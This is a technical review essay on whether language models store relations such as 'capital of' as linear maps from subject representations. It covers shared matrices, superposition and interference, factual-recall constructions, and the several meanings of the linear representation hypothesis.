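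This explanation is still a conjecture. Rohweder and colleagues showed that subject terms are largely interchangeable within two pairs of relations in one model. They did not fit a single matrix with a separate constant for each relation, and no published study of language models appears to have tested such a fit on new subjects.

Other subject terms also worked less well for countries. With a subject term from a prompt about currencies, the map kept 6 of the 12 correct capitals and 5 of the 12 correct largest cities. The entity lens, which uses a prompt that names no relation, did about as well. The matrices therefore seem to have a common part that carries general information about a country and a more specific part that the two city relations share. The currency prompt's partial success is surprising because the full map for currencies hardly ever finds a currency.

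Capitals and largest cities are also an easy case for a shared matrix. Let u_x and u_y be the unembeddings of two possible answers. If two relations share W, changing from the first to the second changes the difference between the answers' scores by

(u_x − u_y) · (b₂ − b₁)

which does not depend on the subject. This causes no difficulty for Brasília and São Paulo, because Brasília is always a capital. But suppose that Ana's first language is English and her second is French, while for Luc it is the other way round. Changing the question from first to second language must favour French for Ana and English for Luc. No pair of constants can do both, so these relations cannot share a matrix. Sports and positions don't test this limit either, because no sport is also a position.

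### Other evidence for shared matrices

A study of word arithmetic also supports a shared matrix. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They added up the matrices of 80 heads in Llama-2-7B that copy the meanings of words, to get a single matrix L for all relations. They then tested whether

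L(China) + L(Athens) − L(Greece) ≈ L(Beijing)

The difference L(Athens) − L(Greece) acts as a constant offset for "capital of". When it was added to L of another country, the nearest word to the result was the correct capital 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the same arithmetic on unmodified hidden states. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions of the matrix L worked about as well.

This test is easier than faithfulness because it compares the result only with other words in the task, not with the whole vocabulary. The arithmetic also applies L to the object, whereas a relation map must produce an output that the model's own decoder can read.

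A single matrix was not enough for every relation in this study either. A second matrix, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes in spelling, such as from "code" to "coding". No single matrix and constant c of this kind can represent opposites. If adding c turned "possible" into "impossible" and "impossible" back into "possible", then adding it twice would change nothing, so c would have to be zero. This is consistent with the separate block that Christ and colleagues found for opposites.

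Word forms are probably another exception. Xia and Kalita found that the matrix alone reproduces nearly all of GPT-J's word forms. If one relation turns "walk" into "walked" and another turns it into "walking", both without adding a constant, their matrices must differ. The constant matters more for facts about the world, and adding an average offset to the subject vector worked best on the relations where the matrix alone did badly. A shared matrix is therefore more plausible for facts than for grammar.

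Models may also have separate components that produce the two parts of a map. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8B adds to the score of each possible answer, and traced these contributions back to the words of the subject or the relation. Some heads, which they call subject heads, draw mainly on the subject and extract the same facts about it whatever the question. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads draw mainly on the words for the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries. Neither kind of head is usually enough on its own to find the answer, but the correct answer gets a high score from both.

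A relation head, which reads only the relation, contributes the same vector for every subject, so its effect would be part of the anchor. A subject head's effect would be part of the subject term and would be similar for all relations, which would explain why subject terms can be swapped. But Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which read both the subject and the relation, and their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. No one appears to have checked whether relation heads produce the anchor and subject heads produce the subject term.

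Individual neurons can also serve several relations. For each of 12 relations, *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the 3,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B that best distinguish prompts about that relation from prompts about others. The relations for fathers and mothers share 2,053 of these neurons, but this may be because they also share many subjects. The relations for occupations and athletes' positions share 297 neurons, even though they have almost no subjects in common. Two sets of 3,000 chosen at random from the 835,584 neurons examined would share about 11.

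These neurons respond to the relation in a prompt, so sharing them does not mean that two relations share a map from subjects to objects. Switching off the neurons for athletes' sports made Llama-2 much worse at naming athletes' positions, but switching off the neurons for positions did not make it much worse at naming sports. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model must identify the sport before it can find the position. The subject terms in OLMo-3-7B show no comparable asymmetry. The term for positions works almost as well for sports as the term for sports does for positions.

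## Why would a network store a relation linearly?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and this goal doesn't specify how they should represent relations. A model could store each fact separately, in which case a map fitted on some countries would be useless for others. But the maps for capitals and sports do work on new subjects. The simplest explanation is that the subject vector already contains the answers to many questions, added together, and the map only has to extract one of them.

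### Adding facts together in one vector

Suppose a model stores each person's birthplace and occupation, and has a fixed vector, or code, for each place and each occupation. A person's subject vector is the sum of their two codes. In four dimensions, the codes could be (1, 0, 0, 0) for London, (0, 1, 0, 0) for Paris, (0, 0, 1, 0) for physicist and (0, 0, 0, 1) for singer.

A physicist born in London then has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0). Setting the last two numbers to zero leaves the code for London. This operation is a projection, a kind of matrix, and it gives the right birthplace for every person, however many there are. It works because the birthplaces occupy one subspace and the occupations another, at right angles to it. A second matrix can turn the codes into unembeddings, and the product of the two matrices is a relation map.

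Now let the subspaces overlap. All codes still have length 1, and London and Paris are still at right angles. But the code for physicist has a cosine of c with Paris and −c with London, and the code for singer has the opposite cosines. If we score each city by the dot product of its code with the subject vector, a physicist from London scores 1 − c for London and c for Paris. The occupation's unwanted contribution is called interference. Paris wins as soon as c exceeds 0.5. With c = 0.6, two of the four kinds of people get the wrong city:

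| Person | Score for London | Score for Paris | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist from London | 0.4 | 0.6 | Paris |
| Singer from London | 1.6 | −0.6 | London |
| Physicist from Paris | −0.6 | 1.6 | Paris |
| Singer from Paris | 0.6 | 0.4 | London |

A better map might still exist, because a city's own code is not always the best direction for reading it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that interference depends on the overlap between the codes and the readout directions, which can differ from the codes. For example, we can write the codes for London and physicist as (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The readout direction (1, 0.75) gives 1 for London and 0 for physicist, so the interference disappears. However, this direction is 25% longer than London's code, which makes the readout more sensitive to noise.

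This correction requires enough dimensions. Suppose all four codes lie in a plane, with London at (1, 0), Paris at (0, 1), physicist at (−0.71, 0.71) and singer at (0.71, −0.71). The four possible subject vectors then lie on one straight line. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives their positions along it:

| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Physicist from Paris | −2.4 |
| Physicist from London | −0.4 |
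| Singer from Paris | 0.4 |
| Singer from London | 2.4 |

Under any affine map, London's lead over Paris changes at a constant rate along the line, so the answer can switch only once. The right answers switch three times, so no single map works. Two maps are enough, one for physicists that switches at −1.4 and one for singers that switches at 1.4. The sign of a subject's position shows which map to use, so the split by kind of subject is informative, and it is necessary because there are too few dimensions.

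Superposition means storing more features than a vector has dimensions, such as four codes in a plane. Here the subject vector is a sum of codes, yet no linear map can read the birthplace from it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (the vector is a sum of codes) from linear accessibility (a linear map can read the feature), and shows that the first does not guarantee the second. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for cases where no linear decoder can recover a feature accurately.

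Real hidden states have much more room. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), if k features are active in d dimensions, the interference is of order √(k/d). For 40 facts in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.1, against a signal of 1. If the codes point in random directions, the strongest interference among 1,000 wrong answers would typically be about 0.3. A subject vector could therefore hold dozens of facts and still allow one linear map for each relation.

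### A theorem about storing facts in subject vectors

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a small network can use this kind of storage. The theorem concerns N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs the subjects with N possible answers at random, one answer per subject, and all relations share the same set of answers. A transformer with one layer can answer all N × R questions correctly with vectors of dimension

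d = 6R log₂ N + 1

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions.

The proof gives each of the N answers a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each either 1 or −1. With 4,096 answers, a code has 72 entries, so its dot product with itself is 72. One can choose the codes so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most 54. A subject's vector consists of R blocks, and block j contains the code for the subject's answer under relation j. The vector for relation j has the number j in its last position and zeros elsewhere.

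The attention layer adds the subject and relation vectors, and a small network then has to keep block j and delete the others. For each block ℓ it computes f = 2|j − ℓ|, which is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for every other block. It then replaces each entry v in the block with

ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If f is 0, the result is v. If f is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because v is either 1 or −1. The sum of the blocks is then the code for the right answer.

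The nonlinearity is therefore in the choice of relation. The value of f depends on j and not on the subject, so for a fixed relation the network applies the same linear operation to every subject, copying one block. In this construction, the Jacobian at a single subject would give the exact relation map for all subjects. A second version of the proof replaces the small network with R attention heads, one for each relation.

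The same paper has a different kind of solution for an easier case, in which each relation has its own answers and each answer belongs to only one subject. The vector for Paris can consist of a code for France followed by a code for "capital", and the transformer finds Paris by adding the vectors for France and "capital". All relations have the same matrix, the identity, and differ only in their constants. This resembles the shared matrix suggested by swapping subject terms between capitals and largest cities, although those two relations share some answers. The solution also cannot work for currencies, since the vector for the euro would have to contain the codes for both France and Germany.

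### Does training find this solution?

The theorem shows that a solution exists, but training might find another. To test this, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. Even with 16 relations, the models learned all the facts using 128 dimensions, far fewer than the construction in the proof requires. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network, 16 relations required 512 dimensions.

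The gap widens as the number of subjects, N, grows. With eight relations and trainable subject vectors, the number of dimensions required grew with the logarithm of N, in line with the theorem. With frozen vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to N if the network's hidden layer had a fixed size, and roughly in proportion to √N if the hidden layer grew with the number of dimensions.

The researchers then fitted a linear map for each relation and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. In models with enough dimensions, the maps were almost perfectly accurate. Because the facts were random, the answers could not be predicted from similar subjects, so training must have stored the answers in all the subject vectors in a shared format. In the models with frozen subject vectors, the maps did no better than chance.

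A further experiment tested whether the rest of the network stores facts or only selects them. The researchers froze a trained model and invented a new set of random facts. They used the fitted maps to calculate new subject vectors that encoded the new answers in the old format. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, so it had evidently learned a general way to select an answer that did not depend on the original facts. When they repeated this with a model trained on frozen subject vectors, accuracy was near chance.

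Models with too few dimensions made the errors expected from interference. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and in 84% of the errors the model gave the answer to a different question about the same subject. Only 0.4% of random errors would be of this kind. The correct answer was usually close behind, with a median rank of 3 out of 4,096. OLMo-3-7B made a similar mistake when it named the capitals of some countries as their largest cities. For most real relations, the relation map's constant can prevent such confusion, for example by lowering the scores of all occupations when the question is about a birthplace.

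### Looking facts up in the weights

A network can also keep its facts in its weights, with subject vectors that say nothing about the answers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied this with random vectors. Let e_x be the vector for subject x and u_x the unembedding of its object. A single matrix can store all the pairs:

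W = Σ u_x e_xᵀ

Multiplying the matrix W by the vector for France gives the unembedding of Paris plus a small amount of every other capital's, because random vectors overlap slightly. These small contributions mostly cancel in the score of a wrong answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that if every subject has a different object, one matrix can recall up to about d² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the vectors.

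A single linear map can therefore look up all the stored facts in the weights. But it fails for a subject that was not used to build it. If Norway is missing from the sum, its vector overlaps with those of the other countries only by chance, and the map gives the answer for whichever country overlaps most. Testing on new subjects distinguishes this kind of map from one that extracts the answer from the subject vector.

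Lookup also works worse when many subjects share an object. Suppose a matrix stores the sports of m footballers. A tennis player's score for football is then the sum of m random overlaps, typically about √(m/d). Once m approaches d, this score can match the player's score for tennis. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity can then fall from about d² to about d. A nonlinear layer can store more, but its output need not be a linear function of the subject vector.

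They also analysed how a simplified transformer learns its facts. Early in training, it ignores the subject and predicts answers according to how common they are for the relation, so a question about France's capital might produce any capital. It learns to use the subject later. In terms of relation maps, it learns the constant before the term that depends on the subject.

Researchers can only partly explain why a model would put structure in its vectors when it could use a lookup table. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the connections in a graph made of long paths that start at one point. The models learned vectors that reflected distances across the whole graph, although each training fact about a connection involved only two neighbouring points. They could then find paths to endpoints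 for which they had never seen the full path. The paper also shows that such structure can arise even when it is no more compact than a lookup table, so a need to save space cannot fully explain it. The evidence comes from artificial tasks, and the structure reflects distances between points rather than one map per relation.

### From lookup to a linear readout

A model with many layers can look up facts in its early layers and write them into the subject vector, then read out the required fact in later layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found this sequence in GPT-2 and GPT-J by switching off parts of the models.

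The subject vector accumulates facts in the early layers. Geva and colleagues decoded it into its 50 highest-ranked tokens and checked what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share rose to nearly 50% in later layers. Switching off the early feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately, reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

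Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt, and information about the subject arrives in later layers. For 68% of the questions, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 produced an update whose top token was the model's answer. In these cases, decoding the subject vector directly gave the answer an average rank of about 1,000. This fits the low faithfulness Hernandez and colleagues measured when they decoded without the linear map.

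Newer models have a similar profile. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, trained affine maps work best about three quarters of the way through the model.

The lookup in the early layers can be as nonlinear as it likes, since a relation map starts from its result. The readout can be linear because of how attention works. An attention head multiplies the vector it reads by a fixed matrix and by an attention weight, which determines how strongly it reads that token. If several heads with matrices W₁, W₂ and so on read the subject vector s with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, their total output is

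(a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …)s

As long as the weights are the same for every subject, this is a single linear map, however many heads contribute. If the weights differ between athletes and politicians, for example, the two groups may need different maps. Later layers can add further nonlinearity.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate how partial contributions can add up to a correct answer. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a network can add 1 if it is even and 1 if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 get a positive score. In Pythia-2.8B, the feed-forward sublayers at the last token act much like the relation heads, so their contribution would also belong mostly to a relation map's constant.

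### Why training might favour linear structure

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive linear structure from next-token prediction itself. They assume that each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as male or royal. With f(x) for the final hidden state and g(y) for an unembedding, the formula for the model's probabilities gives

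log(p(king | x) / p(queen | x)) = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman" in every context x that leaves gender open. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with f(x) for every such x. The two vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these f(x), so gender has a single direction within the space the f(x) span.

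Concepts are often correlated, so equal odds are a strong assumption. Jiang and colleagues therefore also consider contexts that settle the gender, such as "The queen's daughter is a". Here the model has to make every male word very unlikely, which requires a large dot product between f(x) and the difference for each pair of words. Gradient descent increases all these dot products by adding multiples of the same context vectors to the differences. In the limit, the differences all point the same way, even without equal odds.

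The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. The predicted alignment between sentences and single words also appeared in LLaMA-2, but it was much weaker. The theory explains why a yes-or-no concept might have one direction, but it does not prove that a relation with hundreds of objects has one map.

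Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2021), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, start from older word vectors, which summarise how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Words that appear near "king" tend to be those that appear near "man" or "royal", so the vector for "king" is approximately the sum of the other two. From such patterns, they derive the kind of map that each type of relation needs:

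- Relatedness: the subject and object share some of their typical contexts. A projection onto the shared part is enough.
- Specialisation: one word has all the other's contexts and some additional ones. The map needs a projection and a constant.
- Context shift: some contexts disappear and others take their place. The map again needs both parts.

They compared these predictions with the results of models trained to complete knowledge graphs. The table shows how often three models ranked the right entity in the top ten for relations from the dictionary database WordNet.

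| Relation | Type | Constant only | Matrix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived form ("question", "inquire") | Relatedness | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Topic ("quark", "physics") | Context shift | 43% | 42% | 53% |
| Has part ("aircraft", "cabin") | Context shift | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Is a kind of ("reform" for "land reform") | Specialisation | 20% | 19% | 28% |

Having both parts helps most with the last three relations. This agrees with the finding that GPT-J's word forms need little more than a matrix, while facts about the world also need a constant. The amount of data does not explain the ranking, because "is a kind of" has the lowest scores but makes up 40% of the facts. Allen and colleagues suggest that its long hierarchies make it hard for these models.

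### What each account predicts about splitting a relation

None of these accounts was designed to say how many maps a relation needs, but each has consequences for it.

| Account | Split by kind of subject | Split by object | Split by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers added together in the subject vector | Only if interference differs between kinds and there are too few dimensions to remove it | No | No, but weakly stored facts may be lost |
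| Lookup in weights | Does not help with new subjects | Does not help with new subjects | Does not help; rare facts may be missing |
| Early lookup, then attention heads | If attention weights depend on the kind of subject | No | Only if attention weights depend on frequency |
| Jiang and colleagues | Less likely the longer training lasts | No, for yes-or-no concepts | Perhaps early in training |
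| Allen and colleagues | If the kinds involve different context shifts | If the objects involve different context shifts | No |

Splitting by object is the hardest to justify. If a relation's answers are added into the subject vector, going from a thousand possible objects to a million only doubles the length of the codes in the theorem. Allen and colleagues' account leaves more room for a split. They point out that "car" and "engine" differ in another way than "bus" and "seats", although both pairs link a vehicle to a part. Separate maps for engines and seats might fit better, but choosing between them would require knowing the object. When the differences in context can vary widely, their theory predicts that only the shared part of the vectors is fixed. A map could then produce the right kind of object, such as a person's name, but not the right person.

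For rare facts, interference can produce errors that look like evidence for a second map. If a model stores a rarely mentioned physicist's birthplace, London, at half strength and c is 0.3, the map scores London at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and Paris at 0.3, so it gives the wrong city. At full strength, London would score 0.7 and Paris 0.3. Increasing β would not help, because it multiplies the interference by the same factor. A map that removes the interference would work for both rarely and often mentioned people, so the error would not show that rare facts need their own map.

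Nichani and colleagues show that when storage for lookup is limited and some facts are much more common than others, keeping the most common ones is close to optimal. This could contribute to the correlation between frequency and good maps, but it cannot explain why a map fails on facts that the model answers correctly.

The father relation is such a case, and the theorem about subject vectors does not explain it either, since a thousand fathers would need codes only about 60 entries long. The early layers may rarely write the father's name into the subject vector, and the model may instead retrieve it later, after processing the question. The model could then answer correctly even though the subject vector does not contain the name for a map to extract.

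## What does this mean for the linear representation hypothesis?

If a model retrieves a father's name only after reading the question, the linear map for fathers can fail even though the model represents every name as a direction. Researchers use the term "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, so whether such a failure counts against the hypothesis depends on which claim they mean. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

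### Five claims with one name

| Claim | What it predicts about relation maps |
|---|---|
| A concept is a direction | Each object has a direction, but one matrix need not supply directions for new objects |
| A linear probe can read a concept | A map exists for objects with enough examples |
| Adding a direction changes one concept and nothing else | Edits change the object and leave other facts about the subject alone |
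| A relation is an affine map | One map gives the right object for every subject, including new ones |
| Everything a model represents is linear | A map exists for every relation whose objects the subject vector contains |

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claims about directions, probes and added vectors precise and proved how they are connected. Their theory covers concepts with two values, such as male and female, and pairs of words that differ only in that concept. With g(y) for a token's unembedding and f(x) for the final hidden state, gender has a direction v if every pair satisfies an equation like

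g(queen) − g(king) = αv

for some positive number α, which may differ between pairs. A linear probe follows directly: the log odds of "queen" against "king" equal α f(x) · v, so the same direction v predicts the gender of the next word for every pair.

Changing the gender without changing anything else generally takes a different vector from the one for reading the gender. Suppose the direction for reading female is (1, 0) and the direction for reading French, as opposed to English, is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state makes both female words and French words more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the score for female by 1 and leaves the score for French unchanged. Park and colleagues show that one can choose coordinates in which independent concepts are at right angles and the vectors for reading and changing a concept are the same.

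The causality score tests only half of the claim about added vectors, because it doesn't check whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. An edit counts as a success if the model now outputs "guitar" as Miles Davis's instrument, even if the edit has also changed the model's output for his birthplace.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats these as different hypotheses rather than versions of one. If we change the coordinates of the hidden states with an invertible matrix A, an added vector v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. A probe and an added vector that are the same list of numbers in one coordinate system can therefore differ in another, so evidence for one hypothesis does not automatically support the other.

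Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B. For each pair of words, they compared the difference between the two unembeddings with the average difference for the other pairs. For every concept except the relation between things and their parts, the differences lined up much better than those between random words.

Countries and capitals passed the test, but passing does not establish that there is a relation map. It shows that g(Paris) − g(France) and g(Rome) − g(Italy) are roughly parallel. If these differences also had the same length, adding one fixed vector would turn any country's unembedding into its capital's, which is an affine map whose matrix is the identity. But the definition lets the lengths vary, and if they do, an affine map may not exist. The test also compares unembeddings, whereas a relation map starts from a hidden state in an earlier layer, and the theory does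 not cover earlier layers.

Many concepts do not come in pairs of words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, and adds that one pair can reflect several concepts at once. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal". It represents each concept as a vector with a definite length, and a set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile as a solid shape with one of these vectors at each corner. The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

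This gives each object in a relation a vector but provides no evidence for or against a shared matrix. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same shapes and right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

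### What does a failed map refute?

A single relation without a good affine map would refute the claim that all relations are affine maps from the subject vector at one layer. The best candidate so far is "father of".

The claim that each object has a direction would be much harder to refute. A successful map implies a direction for every object it covers, but a failed map shows only that the directions it supplies are wrong, and others might be right. Researchers can check for such directions in the case of sports by training a separate probe for each sport and testing it on new athletes. This test is impossible for fathers because nearly every father has only one child in the dataset.

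If separate linear probes worked for all of a relation's objects, we could normally combine them into one linear map. So if a relation has many subjects per object and we still can't find a good map after training on plenty of examples, that is evidence that linear probes fail for at least some of its objects too.

The claim that a model represents everything linearly is about how it stores information, so it can be true even if the child's vector does not contain the father's name. A relation map's failure would refute the claim only if the name were shown to be in the vector in a nonlinear form. A correct answer from the model does not show this, because its later layers may retrieve the name from their weights. Better evidence would be a nonlinear probe that finds the right objects for new subjects where an affine map cannot. No published study appears to have shown this for fathers or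 CEOs.

Even then, one version of the hypothesis could still be true. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the hypothesis is that the hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. The example of four codes in a plane showed that such a sum can contain a birthplace that no affine map can read.

Lee and colleagues object that the most common version of the hypothesis, that models represent some features as directions, cannot be refuted, because any counterexample can be left out of the "some". They propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The claim is then that some linear map, with weights W and bias b, keeps the average error at or below ε. Testing whether the model uses this linear representation is a separate step that requires an intervention.

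If we measure error as the share of wrong answers and set the tolerance at 40%, we get the threshold that Hernandez and colleagues used. By that threshold, the map for capitals in OLMo-3-7B passes on the 24 countries of the original dataset but fails on the 22 whose capital is not their largest city, though the two tests also used different settings. We therefore need to specify which countries we mean before we can say whether "capital of" is linear in this model.

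The definition has two weaknesses when applied to relations. First, if the distribution is just the dataset, even "father of" can count as linear, so the distribution has to include subjects not used to fit the map. Second, use counts only for features that pass the readability test. GPT-J's map for currencies would narrowly fail that test, although nearly all edits made with it succeed.

A relation that needs two maps would fail this test on all its subjects and pass it on each group separately.

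### Do known nonlinear codes look like several maps?

Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified the piece on a square as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

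The first question, whether a piece is black, looks nonlinear because the answer depends on two features. Let m be 1 for a piece of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A piece is black if mt = 1. No affine function of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases, but we can use two maps, m on black's turn and −m on white's. We can tell whose turn it is without knowing the colour of the piece, so the split is informative. But we need only one map if we ask about the feature the model represents, which is whether the piece belongs to the player about to move. A relation between people, places or companies might also need several maps because the relation we have named is not the one the model uses.

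Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. To test whether the models use the circle to answer, they moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's position on it and replaced the rest of the hidden state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. But a circle can exist without being useful for the task. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, whereas Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 right.

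These results count against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against linear structure in general. A circle lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in this sense. A circle is almost the reverse of a relation that splits into several maps, because one rotation matrix covers all twelve steps from one month to the next, as one did for the ten numbers in modular addition.

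For other relations, a circle could make several maps necessary. The seasons occupy four separate arcs on the circle of months, so one affine map can read them. The number of days in a month mostly alternates between 30 and 31 around the circle, so no affine map can read it from the circle alone. In a real hidden state, the thousands of other dimensions may contain the missing information.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues describe the encoding that most resembles a split. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single hidden state. Small networks used the same directions for a symbol at every position and encoded the position in the size of the symbol's vector.

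A version with two symbols and one dimension shows how this works. Let A be 1 and B be −1, and let the hidden state be the first symbol plus half the second:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.5 |
| A, B | 0.5 |
| B, A | −0.5 |
| B, B | −1.5 |

The sign gives the first symbol, so one linear map can read it. The second symbol alternates down the table, so no single affine map can read it. Two maps can, with a cutoff at 1 if the first symbol is A and at −1 if it is B. This split is real and informative because the sign shows which map to use before we know the second symbol. It has the same structure as the earlier example, in which physicists and singers needed separate maps for their birthplaces.

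The network outputs the first symbol, subtracts it from the hidden state, and reads the next symbol in the same way, so it does not need a separate map for each case. With 30 symbols, describing how to read the third one directly could take 900 maps, one for each possible pair before it.

Csordás and colleagues tested which code a network uses by replacing symbols in its hidden state and checking whether it repeated the altered sequence. They based one edit on the assumption that each position has its own linear subspace, another on the assumption that each pair of neighbouring symbols does, and the last on the assumption that the code is based on size.

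| Numbers in the hidden state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Code based on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Linear codes appear in larger networks. The edit based on size still works in the largest ones, although they have a separate subspace for each position, so this is another case where a successful edit does not show how the network stores information. Failed probes can also mislead. In networks with 64 numbers, a nonlinear probe that predicted the whole sequence at once failed, although the information was there.

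Language models probably don't store facts about a subject this way. A code based on size has to be unpacked in order, but a model must be able to find a person's birthplace without first finding their occupation. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not test transformers. They suggest that large language models might still face similar pressure, because these models store a vast number of features in comparatively small hidden states.

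### Is linearity a fact about what a model has learned?

Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear map for a relation, then every model with the same next-token probabilities has one too, even if their hidden states differ.

Let s be a text, such as a subject's name, and s + q the same text followed by a question. In their definition, a model represents q linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

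P f(s + q) = P(A f(s) + a)

Here f is the final hidden state, and P keeps only the directions that matter for a chosen set of answers. This condition is much stricter than faithfulness because it has to hold exactly and for every text.

The proof is short in the simplest case, where P keeps all directions and both models have hidden states of the same size. It also assumes that each model's hidden states, and the differences between its unembeddings, span the whole space. If the two models give the same probabilities, they give the same log odds, so f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) is the same in both for every text x, every token y and a fixed token y₀. These numbers determine the hidden state, because the differences span the space. There is therefore an invertible matrix B such that f(x) = B f̃(x), where f̃ is the other model's hidden state. Substituting this into f(s + q) = A f(s) + a gives

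f̃(s + q) = B⁻¹AB f̃(s) + B⁻¹a

so the other model represents q linearly too, with a different matrix.

The general theorem drops the assumption about spanning the space and allows hidden states of different sizes. Instead, it requires that the map involve only the parts of the hidden states that affect the predicted probabilities. To see why this is needed, suppose every token has the same third number in its unembedding. The third number of the hidden state then has no effect on the predicted probabilities. If one model's map reads an answer from that number, another model could store the number's cube instead, make the same predictions, and have no affine map for the relation.

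When the theorem applies, linearity is a property of what a model has learned to predict. In the simple case, the log odds determine the hidden state, so linearity means that the log odds of the answers to a question are fixed weighted sums, plus constants, of the log odds for the next token after the subject alone. If this held for capitals but not for fathers, the difference would lie in the probabilities rather than in how a particular model encoded them.

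Real models only roughly agree in their predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model may have too few dimensions to match the distribution of real text. These models also give some probability to every sequence, including those that never occur in real text. And the theorem assumes a shared vocabulary, which models from different developers usually lack.

Rough agreement between two models' predictions may not be enough even for rough linearity. Suppose both models are almost certain that "Paris" comes next, but one gives "Oslo" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100 million. These probabilities differ by only about 0.01 percentage points, but the log odds of "Oslo" against "Paris" differ by about 9, and the hidden states have to reflect that difference. The theorem is therefore compatible with results like those of Valer and colleagues. Their linear probe on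 the final layer matched Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the tense of a sentence much better than Gemma-2-2B's (a KL divergence of 0.02 against 0.23).

The theorem also covers only final hidden states, while most relation maps start from a subject vector in an earlier layer. Two models can give the same output after quite different computations, so the theorem cannot explain why relations rank in a similar order in GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B. Lee and colleagues note that the theories of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues also concern the final layer, but that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which nobody has explained.

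### A general rule or a patchwork?

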